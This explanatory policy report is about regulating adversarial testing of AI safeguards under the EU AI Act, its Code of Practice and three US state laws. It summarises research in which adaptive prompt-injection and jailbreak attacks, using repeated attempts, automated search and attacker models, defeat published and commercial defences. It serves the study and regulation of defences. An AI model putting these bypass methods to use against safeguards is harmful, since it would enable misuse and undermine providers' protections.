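# How regulation can require adversarial testing of AI safeguards

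## What it means to test a safeguard against an attacker

In adversarial testing of AI safeguards, people or programs try to make an AI model do something its developer has tried to prevent. The practice comes from computer security, where organisations hire people to break into their own systems. Many AI companies now do it voluntarily, and lawmakers have started to ask for it.

A safeguard, here, is a technical measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. Legal texts often call this a "mitigation". The provider is the company that develops the model and makes it available. A regulator will learn little about whether a safeguard works from the provider's description of it, since a filter that stops every careless request may still fail against someone who spends a weekend trying to get around it.

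### The main safeguards

A provider can start by filtering the training data. If it removes specialist virology papers, the model should learn less virology, and a user who gets past every later safeguard will get less virology knowledge from it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI and its risks, this kind of filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It is also expensive and prone to error on datasets of the size developers use.

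In refusal training, developers reward the model for declining harmful requests, so that it refuses, for example, to tell a user how to poison a neighbour. They also build their own attacks and train the model to withstand them, which they call adversarial training.

Filters are programs that run outside the main model. An input filter, often a smaller AI model, checks each request before the main model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. If someone disguises a forbidden question well enough that the main model answers it, the output filter can still recognise the subject of the answer and block it.

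Account monitoring covers a user's behaviour over time. One blocked question about a toxin might come from a student, but thirty from the same account in a week are more suspicious, and the provider can suspend the account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical deployment in which the provider suspends the account, warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. The provider also checks identities, because a ban does little if the user can quickly open a new account.

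With staged access, a provider gives the riskier version of a product to fewer people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Anthropic made Fable generally available with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It limited Mythos to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

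All of these need upkeep. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives upkeep its own category in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. These "maintenance safeguards" keep the other measures effective as new attacks appear. Clymer and colleagues imagine a provider that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. A test result for such a system describes the safeguards in place on the day of the test.

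Providers usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. Testers therefore have to decide which layers to switch on. An output filter may stop an attack that defeats refusal training, in which case testing the model alone will overstate the danger. Testing with a filter that the provider later removes from some of its products can understate the danger in those products.

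### What the model can do, and whether the safeguard holds

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. Evaluators often run it on a helpful-only version, which is the model without its refusal training. A safeguard test measures whether someone who wants to use a dangerous capability can access it when the safeguards are in place. People often confuse the two, partly because both can involve experts asking a model about dangerous subjects.

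OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of both ability and safeguards for the same model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a set of jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor. The ExploitBench score measures Astra's ability and doesn't show how often it will refuse. But it gives reason to worry about the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse, since those failures would matter much less if the model could not write a working exploit.

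Anthropic's paired release of Fable and Mythos separates the two questions even more clearly. Both share one underlying model, so a finding about that model's maximum capabilities applies to both, but a finding that Fable's safeguards held against a determined attacker gives a regulator no information about Mythos.

The distinction also affects how a provider argues that a release is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. In the first, an inability case, the provider argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so safeguards play little part. In the second, used once the model has the capability, the provider has to show that its mitigations prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute makes the same distinction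 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Company policies also make it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds and deployment mitigations as separate components of these policies.

The main European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission published in July 2025. It has separate appendices on drawing out everything a model can do and on whether the mitigations work, "including under adversarial pressure".

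In both kinds of test, too little effort makes a model look safer than it is. An evaluator who prompts the model badly will conclude that it can do little, and an attacker who gives up early will conclude that the safeguard is strong. Safeguards can also distort a capability test. If the model still refuses requests during the test, the refusals count as failures and the model looks less capable than it is. The European Commission's Code cites this problem as a reason to give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix it.

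### Static tests and adaptive attackers

Adversarial evaluation is usually called red-teaming. A red team plays the part of the attacker, and its members may be employees, contractors, outside researchers or automated attack programs. The term is also used loosely for exploring a new model to find risks nobody has thought of, without targeting a particular safeguard. A rule that requires only "red-teaming" therefore leaves it unclear whether the provider has to attack its safeguards.

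A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen before anyone examines the safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI gave the model a set of adversarial prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity subjects and measured the share it refused. Attack programs had generated the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from a program that had not been used to produce Astra's training data, which gives some check on whether the model's refusals extend beyond the attacks it trained on.

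Static tests are cheap to run, and anyone with the same prompts can repeat them. They are useful for comparing versions and checking that an old vulnerability has stayed fixed. But a score on a fixed set of prompts depends heavily on which model the attacks were designed to beat. OpenAI says its older models scored low because the prompts were built to beat them. Astra faced attacks tuned to its predecessors, which is an easier test than facing attacks tuned to Astra.

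An adaptive attacker studies the safeguard and changes its approach based on how the safeguard responds. OpenAI tests with automated attackers that converse with the model over several turns and adjust their strategy to its replies. The attackers get *n* attempts, and OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

The number of attempts an attacker can make matters more than it may seem to. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against a user who tries 100 times. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence probably overstates the safeguard's strength. Experiments in which adaptive attackers broke published defences support this.

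OpenAI ran both tests on the main model without the filters that protect it in production, and states this plainly in the system card. Measuring one layer of protection this way is legitimate, provided the reader knows that the results cover only that layer.

A red team can also measure how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard, which is more useful than a yes or no. In Clymer and colleagues' method, each red-teamer works through a set of harmful requests, and graders score every answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model would give. The scores produce a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got fulfilled after a given number of hours. The provider can then consider whether that much effort would deter the people it is worried about.

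The review mentioned above warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean that the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources. It adds that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome considerably. A rule can specify each of these or leave it to the provider.

### The layers in which a requirement can sit

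A testing duty can appear in any of four layers of regulation, which differ in legal force and in how quickly they can be revised.

| Layer | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Usual time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Yes | Years |
| Implementing regulation | Government or agency, using powers that the statute grants | Yes, within those powers | Months to a couple of years |
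| Code of practice or technical standard | Experts, companies and officials; standards bodies | Not by itself, though a statute can give it legal effect | Under a year to several years |
| Guidance | Regulator | No, but it shows how the regulator reads the rules | Weeks to months |

The EU uses most of these layers at once. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in 2024. The Act binds providers, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers may show compliance by other suitable means. In practice the Code still carries some weight, because a provider that ignores it has to work out and defend its own way of showing compliance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called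 the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Experts drafted that chapter in nine months, which is quick by legislative standards. Its chairs recommended a regular review, for instance every two years, though AI can change a lot in that time. They also recommended emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The chairs objected to the Act's threshold for its strictest category, which presumptively covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They had drafted for perhaps 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. The Commission can update the figure without a new Act, and the implementing layer exists to allow this kind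 of correction.

Provisions can also move between layers. The UK government wrote a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, intending it to inform a global technical standard. A statute or contract could later require some organisations to follow that standard.

There is a fairly strong case for regulating adversarial testing through more than one layer of rules. The duty to test against a capable attacker should stay relevant for a long time, but a list of attacks to try would be out of date within months. A legislature that put such a list in a statute would be requiring a static test that is unusually slow to update.

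### Six decisions, and a case to try them on

A hypothetical provider hosts a chat model that users reach through a website. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can run filters and monitor accounts. If it published the model's files, anyone could run the model without the filters or monitoring. Capability tests on the helpful-only version have shown that the model could give real assistance to someone with no biology training who wanted to make a biological weapon. To prevent that, the provider relies on refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring.

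The case is invented, but the worry is standard. Signatories of the European Commission's Code must always consider, among other risks, that a model could significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors seeking biological and other such weapons.

Whoever writes a testing requirement for this provider has to make six decisions, and the provider gets to make any that the requirement leaves open.

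1. The claim. "The model is safe" cannot fail a test. "A non-expert cannot use the model to get meaningful help with a biological weapon" can. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, offers a claim of this testable kind, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces: malicious users cannot get the necessary capability out of the model, for example because its refusals withstand jailbreaks.

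2. The adversary. The rule has to indicate how much skill, money, time and computing power the attacker has. For Clymer and colleagues, a novice is somebody with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A different definition would produce a different test.

3. The testers and their access. The provider's own staff could do the work, or a contractor, or a government institute. They might get only the public chat window, or they might also get the helpful-only version and details of the filters.

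4. The passing result. A finding of "no bypass" after ten hours of attack and the same finding after a thousand hours are different results. The requirement needs some threshold, or at least someone with the authority to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

5. How much the rule prescribes. It could fix the number of hours and the types of attack. It could fix only the result and leave the method open, or it could oblige the provider to write a testing plan of its own and stick to it.

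6. What follows the test. A failure might delay the release, trigger a repair and a second test, or simply go into a report that somebody files. The rule also has to settle how long a pass remains valid, given that both the model and the attacks on it will change.

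## Why a fixed set of attacks gives false assurance

A safeguard can stop every attack in a fixed set and still fail quickly against an attacker who adapts to it. Much of the evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent that reads it will follow them. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Developers use similar training and filters against both, and tests of both show that safeguards do worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

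### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported that they had got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

The developers of these defences had generally tested them either with old attack prompts or with a general-purpose attack program, which they ran on a small computing budget and didn't adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack to suit each defence and improved it using feedback. They used automated search, attacker models trained by trial and error, and a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

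The 12 defences take four approaches: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filter models, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. None resisted attack well. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, but automated search raised it to 96%. The rate reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks.

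For seven of the defences, the researchers report results for both a fixed attack and their own search on the same benchmark of office and travel tasks. The search could make up to 800 queries per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
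| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini are more troubling for a regulator. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, so anyone relying on that test would have seen eight perfect scores. But the adaptive search succeeded on between 47% and 81% of tasks. The search often needed few queries. In its successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

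As a group, people did better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This somewhat overstates the human advantage, because it pools everyone who tried a scenario but counts only one run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

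Humans may already have lost that advantage. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained on a very large scale. On scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, the model found more working attacks than the human red-teamers had. A rule that treats human testing as the only serious kind would therefore be out of date, although AI attackers sometimes refuse to attack.

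### The same gap in other experiments

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of extra attempts within a single experiment. In each of 945 contests, an AI attacker tried to make an AI defender break a rule in one of 21 scenarios, for example by revealing a password. The attacker remembered its earlier failures, while the defender started each round afresh. Three commercial models played both roles.

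The attacker succeeded in the first round 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. (The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) Success rates were still rising at the 15-round limit, so an attacker with more rounds would probably have done better. Most pairs of models had only five contests per scenario, so the small differences between models are unreliable, but the increase from the first round to the fifteenth is much larger than those differences.

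*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences and bypassed each of them more than 50% of the time. On one agent, training against attacks had cut the success rate from 56% to 12% before the researchers adapted their attacks to that defence. The experiment was small, with 100 test cases and two small open models. It also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence, so it is better evidence that these defences have weaknesses than that an outsider would easily find them.

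Realistic attacks give nearly the same false assurance as invented ones when nobody has written them with the tested models in mind. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected realistic attacks, mostly from live websites, and replayed them against seven models on 1,024 tasks. The unaltered attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

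### An earlier round with image classifiers

Researchers had seen this before with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it very slightly. From about 2017 to 2020, researchers published many defences against such altered pictures, and other researchers broke them. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defences published at top conferences.

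*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) advises researchers to finish a defence before building adaptive attacks on it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again with knowledge of the new version. The paper also recommends counting a defence as having failed on an image if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on 40 out of 100 images and another succeeds on a different 40, the defence has failed on 80.

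A year later, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect", and blamed this largely on the difficulty of evaluating security. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of the field, one of the main points in their advice to authors and reviewers is that a defence should come with a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. Without one, nobody can tell whether a successful attack refutes the claim made for the defence.

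Evaluations remained weak even with this advice available, so *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) built new attacks for each of thirteen published defences. The paper added that the defence techniques might still have some merit, but that nobody could know this without a strong adaptive test.

Nasr and colleagues think that testing of language-model defences has since fallen below the standard that image researchers had reached a decade ago. This is partly because standard algorithms could break most image defences with little computation, but researchers have no equally dependable algorithm for language models. A serious test therefore takes more resources and skill.

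### Why the fixed test misleads

Developers train their models on known attacks, and a model can learn to resist those attacks without learning to resist many others. According to Wallace and colleagues, collections of attacks are small enough that models quickly overfit to their patterns. This can happen even when the developer is honest.

Google DeepMind would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness to prompt injection if it had tested only a fixed set of attacks, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the model to resist prompt injection, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built to beat Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When the researchers built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the strongest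 succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario. The fixed prompts covered different tools, so these rates aren't exactly comparable with the 18%.

The way people assemble fixed sets adds to the false assurance. In the public competition that *GPT-Red* draws on, participants found far fewer successful attacks against the robust models, so the weaker models supplied most of the attacks in the resulting benchmark, as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains. A developer using that benchmark would test a robust model largely on attacks that beat weaker ones.

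Keeping the attacks secret helps a little because it makes them harder to train against, but a fixed set still cannot be adapted to the safeguard being tested. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) withholds the operational details of its attacks, partly so that developers cannot game the test. However, it acknowledges that some of the attacks are several years old, and that attacks optimised against one model do not always work on others.

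Attackers move after the provider has released the model, so they can respond to its safeguards. Researchers disagree about how much of this advantage comes from studying the safeguard and how much comes from trying again. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, separated the two. On a sample of 100 harmful requests, fixed prompts beat their best defence on 11. An attacker with ten attempts, who could not see the model's replies, beat it on 41. Letting the attacker read the replies raised that only to 48. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detectors for Google's models, similarly reports early experiments in which repeating the first attempt worked better than adapting.

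Jain and colleagues found the opposite. In their test, attackers who remembered earlier rounds won 13 contests out of 36, and attackers without that memory won none, although both had 15 attempts. The results may differ because the attacking models differed in ability. Bayoumi and colleagues used a small model that would struggle to learn much from a refusal, while Jain and colleagues used some of the strongest commercial models of early 2026. Either way, a test that tries each prompt once gives attackers neither repeated attempts nor memory of earlier rounds.

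A fixed test also gives an average, but an attacker can look for the weakest point. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, yet it failed in 9 of 15 contests in the password-protection scenario, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed once.

Everyone who uses a hosted model faces much the same safeguards, so a bypass that one skilled person finds can serve many unskilled ones. Jain and colleagues replayed inputs that had succeeded in contests. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the model that had originally failed, but in only 12% against the other two models. Old attacks therefore remain a danger to the product they were made for, but they are a poor test of other products.

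### Do commercial systems escape the problem?

A provider could fairly object that many of these defences were research prototypes, and that the attackers had advantages real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. When they tested filters, they also gave the automated attacker each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user of a chat website would not see. They left out one family of designs, including a system called CaMeL, that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have failed by design against these designs in most of the scenarios they chose. But such systems suit only some tasks, and they would do little to stop a user from getting dangerous information by asking the model directly.

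Commercial products were among the systems that failed, which weakens the objection. Model Armor is a Google product, and Gemini 2.5 is a Google model whose training was meant to prevent these attacks. Also, not every attacker needed unusual resources. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacks on one consumer graphics card, at about four minutes per harmful request.

The stronger part of the objection is about layered safeguards. The provider in the invented case combines refusal training, filters and account monitoring, and there is good evidence that combining safeguards helps. When Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt of the trained Gemini 2.5, the attack success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. They suspect that the warning suits their simple scenario and might work less well in a complex one.

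Bayoumi and colleagues tested layers more directly. Their defence marks the user's message as untrusted, reminds the model of its safety duties, and then has the model review its own answer before release. On 300 harmful requests, they got these attack success rates from two small open models:

| | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten adaptive attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten adaptive attempts |
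|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layers clearly reduced the danger on both models. The fixed test was still untrustworthy, because the same defence looked fairly strong on both models but turned out to be much weaker on Qwen. On Qwen, almost all of the improvement over a single input defence came from reviewing the answer. Adding a second input safeguard gained about two percentage points, probably because both input safeguards depend on the model obeying an instruction. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the layers fail for different reasons. The combination also increased wrongful refusals of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

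More recent models do resist better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested several models against teams of cooperating AI attackers, with Google's external filters switched off. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries, and in 66% with the full budget of up to 320. Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood it in 1% at full budget. Yet attacks carried over from the public competition were by then succeeding less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, which would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

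The same researchers also ran a small test on Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service, with all of its outside defences, including filters, in place. They succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, using at most 25 queries each, while an existing public attack tool had succeeded in 2. These low numbers support the providers' claim that a complete product is harder to beat than a bare model. But 25 queries is not many, and their attack still succeeded three times as often as the public tool.

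Account monitoring could lower real-world success rates further, since a provider may suspend a user long before the 320th attempt. Testers have also measured how many hours it takes to bypass the safeguards on some commercial models. These times are relevant to what test result a regulator should accept.

### What a regulator can infer

A fixed test can show that a safeguard is still vulnerable to attacks already in circulation, but a pass shows only that those attacks did not work on the version tested. A fixed set of attacks is therefore more useful in a regulation as a minimum requirement than as proof of safety.

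A regulator should be wary of using scores from fixed prompts even to compare products. Bayoumi and colleagues tested two simple defences on Llama. With fixed prompts, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against the first and 8.0% against the second. With adaptive attacks, the rates were 31.3% and 16.3%, so the defence that had scored slightly better on fixed prompts failed about twice as often.

A safeguard can still be useful even if experts have broken it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers, who make up many of the people a provider worries about. The percentages also don't carry over to the provider in the invented case, because most come from prompt injection, where success may mean that an agent sent an email it shouldn't have. Getting usable help with a biological weapon is a different task, and the success rate could be higher or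 lower, but the reason for distrusting a fixed test still applies.

Requiring an "adaptive" test is not enough either, because such a test can be weak. In 8 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence that Shi and colleagues tried, the adaptive attack did worse than one carried over from an undefended model, which is a good reason to require both kinds of attack. Results also depend on the attacker. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, six weaker AI attackers each beat Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries, while Argon itself, used as the attacker, did so in 13%. A provider that tested with a weaker attacker could truthfully report a nearly perfect adaptive result, so the regulator needs to know which attacker the provider used, what that attacker could see and how many attempts it had.

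## What laws and codes now require

The European Union and three American states now require developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they manage severe risks. Only the EU's rules also call for adversarial testing, and the most detailed version of that duty is in a voluntary code.

### The European Union

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which they must document. "Systemic risk" is the Act's strictest category for general-purpose models. The duty has applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

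Article 55(1) requires adversarial testing of the model, but the clause on testing doesn't mention safeguards. A provider could read this as allowing it to search for dangerous behaviour in whichever version of the model is convenient, without attacking the filters that users face. The Commission could answer that the same Article requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and that testing without the safeguards can't show whether a provider has done so. The Commission's argument seems stronger, but the wording doesn't settle the dispute. The Article also doesn't specify who should carry out the attack, how long it should last or what counts as a pass.

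The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) fills in some of these gaps for companies that sign it. According to its text, the Code is a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had breached Article 55 even if the signatory had done everything in the Code.

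In Measure 5.1, signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model to remove its refusals. Signatories must consider how they release the model. The provider in the invented case keeps its model on its own computers, so outsiders can retrain it only if the provider offers that as a service. If it published the model's files, anyone could retrain the model.

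Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to assess how well their safeguards work, including under adversarial pressure. The depth of the assessment must match how much they rely on those safeguards in judging the risk acceptable. A provider that has shown its model can't help a novice build a weapon relies little on the model's refusals, so light testing is enough. The model in the invented case can help, so its provider must test the refusal training, filters and monitoring thoroughly.

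This sensibly directs effort to where a failure would do the most harm, but it lets the provider decide how much it is relying on each safeguard. A provider that underestimates what its model can do will also conclude that its safeguards need less testing, so one error in a capability test would weaken the assessment of both the model's capabilities and its safeguards.

Signatories must also use techniques that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The Code doesn't distinguish between static tests and adaptive attackers. But after the experiments by Nasr and colleagues and others, a provider would struggle to argue that a fixed set of old prompts meets this standard. The AI Office could decide that it doesn't without changing the Code's text.

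The Code is much vaguer about the attacker. Evaluators have to match the abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk, but the provider works out who those actors are. The Code does give a detailed profile of an outsider who might try to steal the model. This attacker is roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. There is no similar profile for misuse that would tell a tester how many people should attack a biology filter, or for how long. The drafters could probably write one, since they wrote one for theft.

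The provider also chooses and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and adds a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable by those criteria, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The AI Office's main check on these judgements is the Model Report, which providers normally submit by the time they release a model. The report must describe each safeguard and its limitations, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would be too few to show much about a red team's thousands of attempts, but the AI Office can ask for more.

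### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties begin a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

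The three laws share most of their definitions. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address "catastrophic" risks, in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The laws list expert-level help with a biological weapon as one route to such an incident, so they would cover the risk in the invented case if the provider were large enough.

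Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must address ten topics, three of which directly concern testing safeguards: how the developer applies mitigations, how it reviews whether they are adequate before deciding to deploy a model, and how it uses third parties to assess whether the mitigations work.

The wording differs slightly between states. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Illinois later adopted California's wording. New York's version is harder to satisfy with a few general sentences, but the requirement is still only for a description.

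None of the three framework provisions requires anyone to attack a safeguard. The provider in the invented case could write that it trains its model to refuse harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, checks each new model against a standard set of harmful prompts, and consults outside experts when it sees a need. That framework would cover all three topics, and the provider could follow it fully without anyone seriously trying to defeat the safeguards.

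These laws can still lead to adversarial testing indirectly, because a developer that promises it in its framework is then legally bound to do it. Several companies already make such promises in their voluntary policies, so the laws turn some existing commitments into duties. But a specific promise creates more legal exposure than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

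The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If a provider announced that its safeguards withstand determined attackers and its only evidence was a static test, a state attorney general might argue that the announcement was misleading. The provider could respond that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the laws accept as a defence. It could also avoid the problem by saying nothing about attackers.

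Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body published a good standard for adversarial testing, large developers would have to explain what they were doing about it, though they could say they were doing very little.

The developer also mostly decides what to do after a failed test. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new model, but none of the three laws sets a result that would block deployment. A successful bypass is not by itself a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report, so getting past every filter without harming anyone would normally not qualify.

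The California and New York legislatures described their purpose as transparency, and both laws include a finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Outsiders can criticise a published framework and compare it with what the company later does.

### What the Illinois auditor has to do

Illinois imposes one major duty that the other two states do not. Large developers must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws. Whether the audit tests safeguards depends on what the auditor must examine.

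The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include duties to publish a framework, follow it, issue transparency reports and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must report on whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The section does not require the auditor to attack the safeguards or even use the model.

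The auditor's work will depend heavily on what the provider's framework promises. If a provider promises that an outside team will attack its filters before every major release, the auditor would have to check that this happened, and could look at the contract, the team's report and what managers did with the findings. If the provider promises only to "evaluate safeguards as appropriate", the auditor has almost nothing to check. A provider could therefore pass with weak tests if its paperwork is accurate, while one with ambitious tests could have to explain why it missed a round.

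The duty could arguably be read more broadly. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which would be an odd requirement for someone who only checks documents. An auditor deciding whether a claim about robust safeguards was misleading might reasonably want to test the safeguards. The act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. An auditor could argue that this includes the model, while a developer could argue that "materials" means documents. The act permits an audit that includes an attack, but the developer and auditor could lawfully avoid one if they both preferred to.

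The audits that other states proposed and then dropped would not have required adversarial testing either. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, with the delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Those auditors, too, would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. New York's bill also originally included a compliance audit, but both states dropped the idea, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

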